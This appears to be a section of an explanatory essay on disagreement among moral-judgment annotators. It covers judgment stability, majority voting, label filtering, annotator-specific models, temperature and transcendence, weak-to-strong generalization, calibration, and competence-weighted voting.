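| Missing context | People may fill the gap the same way again | Adding the missing fact reduces the disagreement |
| Different readings of the question | The answers usually stay the same | Spelling out the question reduces the disagreement |
| Different values | The answers usually stay the same | The disagreement survives both changes and matches what people say they value |

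### Asking the same people again

Suppose 60% of the verdicts on a case are "wrong" and 40% are "acceptable". Perhaps 60% of people always call the act wrong and the rest always call it acceptable, or perhaps everyone is undecided and says "wrong" six times in ten. One round of labels looks the same either way, but asking the same people again would tell them apart. Nobody in the divided population would change their answer, while 48% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) of the undecided population would.

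Most real cases probably lie somewhere between these extremes, and we can calculate where. If a person calls the act wrong with probability *q*, her verdict has a variance of *q*(1 − *q*), and two of her answers differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), exactly twice as much. The same relation holds for two people drawn at random and the variance of all verdicts together. So

share of variation within a person = (how often one person's two answers differ) ÷ (how often two people's answers differ)

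If 12% of people change their answer to the 60/40 case when asked again, noise accounts for 12/48, or a quarter, of the disagreement. The other three quarters come from lasting differences between people. The formula assumes that people judge the case afresh the second time, so those who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem more stable than they are.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". They judged the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise. About half of the ratings (49%) changed. On average, 14% crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not", ranging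 from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Ratings that crossed the midpoint moved by an average of 3.6 points, so few of these changes can have been small shifts around the middle.

The correlation between the first and second ratings averaged 0.66 across the dilemmas, so roughly two thirds of the variation between people's ratings of a dilemma lasted a week. If these dilemmas have correct answers, one of the two verdicts in each reversal must be wrong, so a reversal rate of 14% means that at least 7% of the verdicts were wrong.

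Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back for a third round to test whether they had changed their minds for good reasons, which wouldn't be an error. People who had crossed the midpoint once had about five times the odds of crossing it again, whereas a reasoned change should usually last. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. People may misremember why they changed an answer, but the evidence suggests that most of the changes were arbitrary.

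### Slips, close calls and lasting differences

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at where the changes occur. They asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. In the larger of two experiments, 52 people each answered at least 300 questions over up to ten sessions in two weeks, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session.

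Three of these comparisons were meant to be easy, and people stuck to their usual choice about 99% of the time. On the three controversial ones, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. The last three columns of the table are estimates from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Comparison | Split of all choices | Two people disagree | One person's two answers differ | Share of variation within a person |
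|---|---|---|---|---|
| An easy one | 99–1 | 2% | 2% | nearly all |
| First controversial one | 63–37 | 47% | 20% | 44% |
| Second controversial one | 53–47 | 50% | 19% | 39% |
| Third controversial one | 72–28 | 40% | 17% | 42% |

On the easy comparison, nearly all the dissent came from people who usually agreed with everyone else. Those dissenting answers look like slips, and a vote is a good way to remove them. On the controversial comparisons, more than half of the variation came from people who reliably preferred different patients. These proportions are similar to those for the sacrificial dilemmas, although both samples were mostly British or American and neither study covered everyday conduct.

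Even when the same person answers a question differently, haste doesn't seem to be the main cause. In the second controversial comparison, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients similar priority. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some of them may have been indifferent, and a person who considers two patients equally deserving can choose differently on different days without changing her values.

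Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people who had passed every attention check in at least three sessions. These people changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the features favored different patients. Some participants relied increasingly on the feature they considered most important. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, which would be a reason to prefer their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what they really thought, which would be a reason to prefer the later ones. Their choices alone don't show which explanation is correct.

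Unstable answers also make a person harder to model. When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. No model can predict such people perfectly, because they sometimes give different answers to the same question.

To measure how much more people agree with themselves than with others, Boerstler and colleagues trained a model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Predictions matched on 79.6% of pairs for models of the same person in different sessions, and on 73.4% for models of different people. This gap understates the difference because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, which made them more precise. Imperfect fitting also creates disagreement. When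 the researchers simulated people who always followed one fixed rule, predictions from models of different sessions matched on only 88.6% of pairs.

How consistently people repeat their own judgments limits how much we should expect them to agree with each other. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* applies this idea to a task with no moral content. When people rated twice how dominant a face looked, their own two ratings correlated at 0.62, but ratings from different people correlated at only 0.37. For gender, the figures were 0.87 and 0.79, so most of the stable variation was shared across people. A low correlation between annotators is stronger evidence of lasting differences between them when each annotator's own answers are stable.

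Annotators can differ in whom they care about as well as in how strict they are. *A variance component analysis of the moral circle* examined how much moral concern 836 people in four countries felt for various targets. The ratings depended substantially on who was being judged, on who was judging, and on the combination of the two, as when one person cares more about animals than about criminals and another does the opposite. Subtracting each annotator's average rating would remove differences in strictness but not this kind of disagreement. There were few differences between the countries, so recruiting by nationality would have been a poor way to capture the variety of views.

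### What a vote discards

Suppose 60% of a population firmly believe an act is wrong and 40% firmly believe it is acceptable. Three randomly chosen annotators deciding by majority vote would label it "acceptable", the minority view, about 35% of the time. Two developers who each hired such a panel would get different labels 46% of the time. A panel would be unanimous 28% of the time, making a divisive case look like one on which people agree.

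Larger panels make the majority label less random but hide more of the disagreement. Imagine thousands of similar cases that each divide people 60 to 40, with the majority answering "wrong". A model trained to predict one random person's verdict will assign "wrong" a probability of about 60%, matching the true share. A model trained on the majority votes of three-person panels will assign about 65%, and one trained on panels of 101 people will assign about 98%. The last model predicts the majority view very well, but a user who read its 98% as the level of agreement would greatly overestimate how much people agree.

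### The case for removing disagreement

Mokhberian and colleagues treat much of the disagreement in moral datasets as noise, and tested two ways of removing it before training. The first uses *entropy*, a measure of how widely the labels for a text are spread:

entropy = −Σ *P* log *P*

*P* is the share of annotations that gave a particular label, and the sum runs over all labels. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0 when five annotators agree, 0.50 when they split 4–1 and 0.67 when they split 3–2. The filter deletes the texts with the highest entropy, along with all their labels.

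The second filter deletes single annotations. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. For each annotation, *a* is the text's average distance from other texts with the same label, and *b* is its average distance from texts with the nearest other label. The annotation's *silhouette coefficient* is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.8, the coefficient is −0.2, so the text is closer, on average, to texts with another label than to texts with its own. The filter removes the annotations with the lowest coefficients.

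Mokhberian and colleagues applied the filters to about 35,000 tweets, 16,123 Reddit comments and a set of news articles in which 557 people had highlighted 63,958 passages. They then trained a model to predict the majority label and compared it with models trained after deleting the same amount of data at random. The silhouette filter improved predictions on all three datasets. The entropy filter helped clearly on the tweets and slightly on the Reddit comments, but not on the news. Each news annotator had looked for only one assigned moral concern, so different labels on a passage often reflected different assignments, and many passages had only one label, which left no disagreement to measure.

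The researchers filtered the data before dividing it into training and test sets, which made the test easier too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models trained on filtered data were better at judging difficult texts. Suppose a model correctly predicts 85% of easy labels and 55% of hard ones, and a fifth of the texts are hard. Its score is 79%. Deleting half of the hard texts from the test raises the score to about 82%, even if the model is no better. A convincing experiment would filter only the training data.

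Both filters can also delete a sincere minority. The entropy filter removes the texts on which people are most divided, and the silhouette filter removes readings that differ from the usual reading of similar texts, whether they come from inattention or from an unusual point of view. Mokhberian and colleagues recognise the danger and suggest balancing the deletions across demographic groups, or giving priority to keeping minorities' annotations. (The same danger arises for methods that estimate a judge's reliability from agreement with others.)

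### The case for keeping it

Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, found that knowing who labeled a text helps a great deal in predicting the label, which would not be true if disagreement were only noise. They used the same corpus of 35,108 tweets, each labeled by three to eight of 23 annotators. For each of five moral foundations, the task was to predict whether a given annotator would see a virtue in the tweet (such as care), the corresponding vice (such as harm), or neither.

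An ordinary classifier gives each possible label a score based on the text and converts the scores into probabilities. Ren and colleagues added an Annotator Layer, which adjusts the scores for each annotator. In the simpler version, the model learns three numbers per annotator, one for each label, and adds them to the scores. If "harm" and "neither" have equal scores, and an annotator's number for "harm" is 1 higher than her number for "neither", the model predicts that she is about 2.7 times as likely to choose "harm" as "neither". In the larger version, each annotator has her own set of weights on 256 features of the text, so the model can learn that she reacts strongly to some kinds of tweet and not to others.

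The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most examples of a label and rarely applies it wrongly. On unseen tweets, the average score for predicting individual annotations was 62.6 without the layer, 66.8 with the simple version and 72.8 with the larger one. The gain was greatest for purity, from 56.3 to 72.9, and for authority. Annotators agreed least on three foundations, including these two.

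Part of this gain is almost automatic, because a model without the annotator's identity must make the same prediction for everybody and will be wrong about someone whenever annotators disagree. A predictable difference also doesn't have to be a difference in values. When Ren and colleagues replaced the three learned numbers with a simple measure of how often each person used each label, the model did about as well. Some annotators may just apply moral labels more readily than others. The annotators also worked on different sets of tweets, so part of what the model learned about a person may reflect the topics she was given. Someone who consistently misunderstood the instructions would be predictable too. The researchers couldn't distinguish these explanations without information about the annotators' politics and moral views, which they didn't have.

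Ren and colleagues also admit that their approach does not predict a single combined label well. They had the model predict all 23 annotators' answers to each tweet and averaged the probabilities. The simple version roughly matched an ordinary model trained on combined labels, but the larger version did substantially worse. Many of its predictions were for tweets unlike any the annotator had labeled. This evidence gives a developer who needs only the majority label no reason to prefer the more elaborate model.

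Earlier researchers had tried similar designs, mostly on offensive language. In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) gave each annotator a separate output on top of a shared model. According to Ren and colleagues' summary of this work, such models predict majority labels about as well as ordinary models, sometimes better, and are better at predicting where people will disagree. But they need many labels from each annotator, which large crowdsourcing projects often lack.

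*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) also predicts how individual annotators would label a comment, but it lets the developer decide which kinds of people should sit on the jury and in what proportions. It then draws jurors who fit, predicts their verdicts and combines them. When content moderators chose their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. The method makes the choice of whose views count explicit, but it provides no way to judge whether that choice was a good one.

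Developers can train a model on the full distribution of verdicts, which preserves the division of opinion without modeling individual annotators. If 60% of annotators call an act wrong, the training objective for that case is 0.6 log *p* + 0.4 log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives to "wrong". The objective is highest when *p* is 0.6, whereas training on the majority label pushes *p* toward 1.

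The best-known test of this method used photographs, which have known answers. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected about 50 judgments on each of 10,000 small images. Models trained on the full spread of answers generalised better to new images than models trained on single labels. This result may not carry over to moral cases, where the spread may reflect values rather than unclear images. Measuring the spread accurately also takes many annotators. If the true split on a case is 60/40, the share observed with three annotators is typically off by 28 percentage points. With 32 annotators, the average per dilemma in the Reddit data of Russo and colleagues, it is still off by about 9 points.

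### A rule for dataset builders

Before deciding whether to store a majority label, a developer can ask some of the annotators to judge a sample of cases again after a week or more, in a new order. She then compares how often annotators contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other. If the two rates are similar, most of the disagreement comes from unstable individual judgments, and a vote among more annotators will remove much of it. If annotators contradict themselves far less often than they contradict each other, she adds missing facts, clarifies the question, and gives the cases to a new group. She should keep any remaining disagreement that matches annotators' answers to separate questions about their values, and record it as a distribution or as individual verdicts.

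Suppose 60% of annotators say it is wrong to run a blender at 5 a.m., and only 5% change their answer a week later. If the share rises to 90% when the description adds that the neighbours can hear it, most of the disagreement was about a fact, and the fuller description is the one to label. If the share stays at 60%, and the people who answer "acceptable" also tend to say that what people do at home is their own business, the developer has found a difference in values. With three annotators per case, she can't draw such conclusions about a single case, but she can estimate the rates for a category, such as disputes between neighbours.

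The rule can't detect an error that everyone shares. It can also misclassify a close call as noise, when perhaps neither option is clearly better.

Disagreement is not random error if it persists when people are asked again and follows their values, but that doesn't make every side correct. In 1850, an American slaveholder and an abolitionist would each have repeated their own verdict on slavery a week later, and those verdicts would have matched their values. A dataset that recorded both verdicts would have described the country more accurately than a majority label, but it would not have shown which was right.

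## Can a trained model judge better than its typical labeler?

Developers who keep every annotator's verdict can train a model on the separate verdicts instead of combining them by vote first. Using only the model's most probable answer then has much the same effect as a vote. Without this step, even a perfectly trained model will do no better than its typical labeler.

### Sampling copies the average labeler

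Suppose 70% of a large pool of annotators say it is wrong to run a blender at 5 a.m. A model trained on all their verdicts learns to give "wrong" a probability of 0.7. Language models often answer by *sampling*, or picking an answer at random according to its probability. This model would then answer "wrong" seven times in ten, as would a random annotator. If the act is wrong, both are right 70% of the time. Their accuracy also matches on every other case, so across a whole dataset the sampled answers are right exactly as often as the typical labeler's.

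Developers can change this with a setting called *temperature*. If *z*ᵧ is the model's score for label *y*, its probability at temperature τ is

*P*(*y*) = exp(*z*ᵧ/τ) ÷ the sum of exp(*z*/τ) over all labels

At a temperature of 1, the model samples answers with the probabilities it learned. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most probable answer, so 70% becomes 84% at a temperature of 0.5 and 99.98% at 0.1. Near zero, the model almost always gives the answer that most of its labelers would give. In the earlier example where a shared bias affects 20% of cases, sampling at a temperature of 1 would be right 62% of the time, while always choosing the most probable answer would be right 80% of the time.

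### Beating the best labeler

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can outperform the people who produced its training data. Their bar is the best labeler, which is higher than the typical one. *Transcendence* occurs when

*R*(*f̂*) > max *R*(*f*ᵢ)

Here *f̂* is the trained model, *f*ᵢ is labeler *i*, and *R* is the average reward on the test cases. If a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a mistake earns 0, *R* is accuracy. The theory assumes unlimited data, a model that can fit any pattern, and a labeler chosen at random for each case.

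Proposition 1 states that sampling at a temperature of 1 never achieves transcendence. With *k* labelers,

*R*(*f̂*) = (1/*k*) Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ) ≤ max *R*(*f*ᵢ)

because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. By Proposition 2, a low enough temperature beats the best labeler if, and only if, the model's most probable answer does.

The other two propositions describe cases where this works. In Proposition 3, a single labeler knows every answer but with probability ρ picks a label at random. If ρ is 0.4 and there are two labels, she is right 80% of the time, since half her random picks are correct. Her most probable answer to each question is always right, so one careless labeler could train a perfect model if her errors are completely random.

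Proposition 4 is about specialists. Suppose each of five labelers is always right about a different fifth of the cases and tosses a coin on the rest. Each is right 60% of the time. On any case, one labeler knows the answer and four guess, so the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and its most probable answer is always correct.

Both results depend on people guessing evenly when they don't know. If the five specialists instead pick the wrong label 70% of the time outside their own areas, each is right 44% of the time overall. The model then gives the correct label a probability of 0.44 on every case, so its most probable answer is always wrong. Low temperature magnifies a shared bias, as a large panel does.

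### Chess players and their blunders

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where a strong computer program can measure the quality of play. They trained three small language models, each with 50 million parameters, on the written moves of online games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. By the usual formula, a player rated 1000 would score about 5% against one rated 1500. The models received no rules, ratings or picture of the board, and lost a game if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

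At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, higher than any player in their training data. (Zhang and colleagues put the first model at about 1450 elsewhere in the paper.) The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

Most of the gain came from a few positions. At low temperature, the first model's estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but in some positions it rose by more than 5. The model chose the best move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and that their blunders differ, so pooling their games reinforces the good moves more than any particular blunder.

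Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its players were too similar. They measured how much players' moves varied in roughly 3,000 common positions per dataset, and found less variety in datasets with higher rating limits. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three datasets. The same pattern could also appear if a model this small can't play above a rating of about 1500 without access to the board.

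### Experts who each know a fifth of the facts

Even labelers who are usually wrong can train an accurate model if their errors are scattered. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a large network of invented facts about fictional people and places. Each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had a false belief about each of the rest. The researchers trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on paragraphs by these experts. With 100 experts, the model's most probable answers were right more than 80% of the time, while answers sampled at a temperature of 1 were right only about as often as one expert.

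This result, which they call *skill denoising*, depends on having many possible answers, as in the earlier votes with more than two options. The 80 or so experts who were mistaken about someone's birthplace named many different towns, so the 20 who knew it could still form the largest group. If the only choices were "wrong" and "acceptable", the 80 would all give the same incorrect answer and outvote the 20.

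Abreu and colleagues add that people outside a field often share misconceptions about it, so a vote can't be relied on to correct them. Their second route, *skill selection*, can work even then. It requires people to say more about what they know. For two experts *a* and *b*, a necessary condition is that the average of

(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) × (*g*ₐ − *g*ᵦ)

is positive, where *r* is an expert's expected reward on a case and *g* is the probability that the case's label came from that expert. For example, suppose a nurse is right on 90% of medical cases and 60% of housing cases, and a housing officer has the opposite strengths. Each is right on 75% of an even mixture. If each writes 90% of the labels in her own field, the labels are right 87% of the time, and a model can beat both people even by sampling.

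Developers lose this advantage when they assign cases at random, because *g* is then the same for both people. Letting annotators choose their cases could restore it, but only if they choose cases they judge well. People who comment most often on abortion or eating meat may simply have the strongest opinions.

The third route is *skill generalization*, in which a model combines facts from different experts, none of whom knew them all. Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model could link two such facts. It succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and more than 60% of the time when it wrote out the intermediate step. A moral model might similarly combine one annotator's knowledge of a drug's side effects with another's views on consent, but the experiment covered only factual questions.

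### How one verdict per case can be enough

A model can pool verdicts even if no case has more than one, because adjusting its parameters to fit one case also changes its answers to similar cases. Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 descriptions of noise at dawn, each with one verdict, and 700 of the verdicts are "wrong". A model that treats the descriptions alike gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7 on each, so its most probable answer for all 1,000 is the majority verdict, "wrong".

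In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, one of five experts, chosen at random, sorted each of 10,000 examples into one of ten categories. Each expert used a slightly different distortion of the correct rule. A simple model trained on these labels beat the best expert when the experts differed enough and its temperature was low.

Pooling across cases can also remove correct verdicts. Some of the 300 annotators who answered "acceptable" may have been careless, but others may have noticed that the neighbours were away. If the model doesn't detect that detail, it treats a justified exception as noise.

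A model can learn a bias that follows a pattern as easily as it can learn a moral principle. In the earlier loud-party example, annotators condemned a family 80% of the time when it had one surname and 45% of the time when it had another. If both surnames are equally common, a model that ignores them gives "wrong" a probability of 0.625. Its average score on the training objective (the log-probability of the recorded label) is −0.66. Using the surname raises the score to −0.59, so training pushes the model toward the prejudice. At low temperature, the model always condemns the first family and never condemns the second.

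*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) compared systematic errors with random ones. The researchers trained simple classifiers on only some of the features in a language model's internal representation of science questions. These classifiers made systematic mistakes, which a student model with access to all the features could learn to copy. Students trained on the classifiers' labels did hardly better than the classifiers. When the researchers instead trained students on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the classifiers' accuracy, the students did much better than their labels.

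The researchers then added random errors on top of the systematic ones. The student roughly recovered the accuracy its teacher had before the random errors, but did not go much beyond it. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the mathematics of voting would predict.

### Strong students of weak teachers

The main experiments by Burns and colleagues asked whether a capable model can learn from a less capable one without copying its mistakes. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct answers to find its ceiling. Their measure of success was

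share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between teacher and ceiling. When Burns and colleagues used a GPT-2-level model to teach GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered only about 10% when the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, a task closer to moral judgment than most of the others.

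"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" improved results on language tasks by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. The training target gave weight 1 − α to the teacher's label and α to the student's leading answer, with α rising to 0.75 for the largest models. For the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this increased the share recovered of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method works when the student already has a better idea of the correct answer than the teacher. On a moral question, a language model's leading answer comes partly from what people have written, so it may contain the same prejudice as the labels.

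Several later papers agree that a student gains by not copying its teacher completely. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theory: the student has greater capacity, its training discourages complicated solutions differently, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses early stopping mathematically. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes work in which a student's gain grows with its *misfit*, the difference between its predictions and its teacher's. Burns and colleagues had already seen signs of incomplete copying. Their students' rate of agreement with the teacher often exceeded the teacher's accuracy, so they must have copied some errors, but larger students copied fewer.

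Other work emphasises what the strong model already knows. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies how a weak model's labels bring out knowledge from a strong model's earlier training. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that developers need to check whether the strong model knows the answer before deciding how to use weak labels.

This is less encouraging for human labels than for labels from small models. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues added the teacher's answer to every question, which made the teacher trivially easy to imitate. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and with the confidence method from about 80% to 5%. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be good at predicting human judgments. A model that has read millions of human opinions can presumably predict a common human prejudice better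 than it can predict a small model's quirks, and so copy the prejudice more faithfully.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact version of this idea for simple linear students with several teachers. In the main case, they divide the error in the combined labels into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student's expected squared error is

*A* + the part of the label error it can represent

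where *A* is the error it would have with perfect labels. They describe two situations in which the teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Accurate teachers are therefore not always the most useful ones.

The theory also suggests that if developers delete surnames from the loud-party cases, a model can't represent a bias that depends on them. It will give both families the same label, though that label could still be wrong. Large language models can represent most things people write about, so developers can't count on a model's limitations to filter out human biases.

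Li and Cai prove that comparing the teachers with one another doesn't reveal the error they have in common. In one example, two situations produce identical labels, but the first teacher helps the student in one and harms it in the other. No method can tell these situations apart without some correct labels, however many unlabeled examples it has. The proof covers only linear students, but the same obstacle applies to counting votes.

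Developers have nevertheless tried to find bad labels without an answer key. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) introduces a training method that limits the influence of labels that fit poorly with the rest of the data. The paper reports substantial noise in widely used datasets of human preferences, and better results after removing the suspected errors. Like the filters Mokhberian and colleagues tested, this method could delete sincere minority verdicts.

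### "70% would call this wrong" and "70% likely to be wrong"

A model that gives the label "wrong" a probability of 0.7 is usually predicting that about 70% of annotators would choose it. If these predictions are accurate, the model is *calibrated to agreement*. Someone who uses the model to decide what to do may need it to be *calibrated to correctness*, meaning that verdicts it gives a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time.

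How likely a majority is to be right depends on the judges. The table shows this probability, assuming that "wrong" and "acceptable" are equally likely to be the correct verdict before anyone votes.

| Judges | After a 7–3 vote | After a 70–30 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with competence 0.6 | 84% | above 99.9999% |
| Independent, each with competence 0.4 | 16% | below 0.0001% |
| Competence 0.7 on 80% of cases and 0.3 on the rest | 78% | 80% |

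The majority has a 70% share in both votes, but it leads by 4 votes in the small one and by 40 in the large one. Under the first row's assumptions, the earlier formula for a majority's lead gives odds of about 5 to 1 that the majority is right in the small vote and 11 million to 1 in the large one. That near certainty comes entirely from assuming that 100 people erred independently. With a modest shared bias, the probability that the large majority is right falls to 80%.

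Temperature makes a model's stated confidence even harder to interpret. At a temperature of 0.1, a 70% share of labelers becomes a probability of 99.98% without any added evidence. Developers who want to report how much people agree should use the probability at a temperature of 1, even if they choose the verdict at a lower temperature.

To recalibrate a model to correctness, developers need cases with known answers. They could collect 200 cases on which the model gives its verdict a probability of 70%, and count how many of those verdicts are right. If 160 are, the model should report 80% for similar cases, give or take about 6 points. With moral cases, developers must first choose a reference standard for the right answer, and any limits of that standard also apply to the new probability. If they use the verdicts of a larger panel, for example, the new probability would only be a better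 estimate of agreement.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that a strong model can inherit a weak model's biases, and stresses that the weak model should be well calibrated. The weak models in Burns and colleagues' study were mostly well calibrated, but they had learned from correct answers. Even so, keeping only their most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at 70% to 80%. If annotators share a prejudice, keeping only their most confident labels could backfire, just as keeping only unanimous labels can.

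### Tests on moral data

A limited search found no experiment that trained a model on many people's separate moral verdicts and then tested whether the model was right more often than they were. The evidence that models can outperform their labelers comes mainly from chess, invented facts and other tasks with known answers.

The closest experiments use ETHICS, a dataset of short scenarios that supplied part of Delphi's training data. Four of the 22 language datasets in Burns and colleagues' study came from it, covering justice, duties, virtues and well-being. But one small model, rather than many people, supplied the student model's labels, and the published charts omit the dataset names, so readers can't tell how well the method worked on the moral ones.

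*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) used another part of ETHICS, on everyday moral intuitions. Its prompts ask whether a normal or typical American would find someone's conduct acceptable, so the task is to predict public opinion. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), which introduced ETHICS, left out ambiguous dilemmas, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can correct its labelers on questions that divide them. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization beyond Accuracy* (2024) tested more practical questions in a small study of safety, toxic language and legal reasoning. It found that students recovered part of the gap, though the teachers on safety and law were again small language models.

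Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. They would give every annotator in a large group the same few hundred cases, along with many separate ones, and train a model on the individual verdicts for the separate cases. They would then compare the model with each annotator on the shared cases, once by sampling and once at low temperature. The reference standard would have to come from outside the training labels, for example from verdicts that a different group gave after learning more facts and hearing objections. Pairs of cases that differ only in a surname would show whether the model had also learned the annotators' prejudices, and whether lowering the temperature had made them worse.

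## Does giving reliable judges more weight help?

When every vote counts equally, weaker judges can outvote a better one, as in the earlier example with two judges of competence 0.6 and one of 0.9. Weighting judges by reliability can prevent this if the developer knows how competent each judge is. For moral verdicts, the developer has to estimate competence, and the standard methods estimate it from how often the judges agree with one another.

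### The best weights when competence is known

Suppose a judge of competence 0.9 calls an act wrong, while five judges of competence 0.6 call it acceptable. If their errors are independent, the probability that she is right and all five are mistaken is 0.9 × 0.4⁵ = 0.0092, and the probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6⁵ = 0.0078. The developer should side with the single judge, although her verdict has only a 54% chance of being correct.

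Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, and so into a weighted vote. As Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, recount, Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the most accurate rule gives each judge the weight

log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

where *p* is her competence, and picks the answer with the larger total.

| Competence | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
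|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | −0.41 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 |

The judge at 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and the five at 0.6 have a combined weight of 2.03, so they can't outvote her even when they all agree. With a sixth judge at 0.6, they could. That panel of seven is right 79% of the time by simple majority and 90.1% of the time with these weights. The best judge alone is right 90% of the time, so almost all the gain from weighting comes from not letting weaker judges outvote her.

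A judge who does worse than chance gets a negative weight, so her vote counts for the other side. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* calls such weights mathematically optimal but potentially problematic in real life. A developer who recorded "acceptable" because an annotator had said "wrong" would find that hard to explain to the annotator.

The proof assumes that judges err independently and that, before they answer, both answers are equally likely to be correct. Berend and Kontorovich consider only the independence assumption truly restrictive, since one can estimate from data how often each answer is correct. In moral cases even this estimate is difficult, because someone would first have to know which acts are wrong.

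Weighting judges by competence can make the verdict less accurate if the weights ignore dependence between judges. Suppose two judges of competence 0.8 always give the same verdict. Their combined weight is 2.77, enough to overrule a third judge of competence 0.9 whenever they disagree with her. The weighted vote is then right 80% of the time, so the developer would do better to rely on the third judge alone, who is right 90% of the time.

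### Estimating competence from a track record

When judges have answered questions with known answers, their competence can be estimated as the share they got right. But a judge who got five out of five would then have an estimated competence of 1 and an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a rule that sets each judge's weight to the estimated competence minus one half. No weight can then exceed 0.5, so the rule can't make full use of an outstanding judge. If the estimates are accurate, the judge at 0.9 gets a weight of 0.4 and the five at 0.6 get a combined 0.5, so they outvote her.

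Short records also put judges in the wrong order. If one judge has a competence of 0.75 and another 0.65, the worse one will score higher on a 20-question test about a fifth of the time. With 100 questions this still happens about one time in twenty.

When the correct answers are unknown, judges' accuracy has to be estimated from agreement. In the model in *Towards Group Learning* (2022), an evaluator estimates each expert's competence from how often she expects to agree with that expert, then applies the log-odds weights. How well this works depends on her own competence. If it is 0.6 and errors are independent, she agrees with an expert whose competence is 0.9 on 58% of cases and with one whose competence is 0.6 on 52%, so she at least ranks them correctly. If her competence is 0.4, she agrees with them on 42% and 48% of cases, so she gives the worse expert more weight.

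### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating the correct answers and the judges' error rates together, without an answer key. In the simplest version, it works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each judge with the provisional answers, and estimate how often she says "wrong" when the answer is "wrong" and when it is "acceptable".
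3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer on every case, which gives more influence to judges who matched the provisional answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Keeping two error rates per judge is useful because one of a judge's verdicts can be stronger evidence than the other, while a simple vote counts both the same. The stern annotators in the earlier example recognise 95% of wrong acts but only 40% of acceptable ones. When one of them says "wrong", the odds that the act is wrong rise by a factor of only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. When she says "acceptable", the odds that it is acceptable rise by a factor of 0.40/0.05, or 8.

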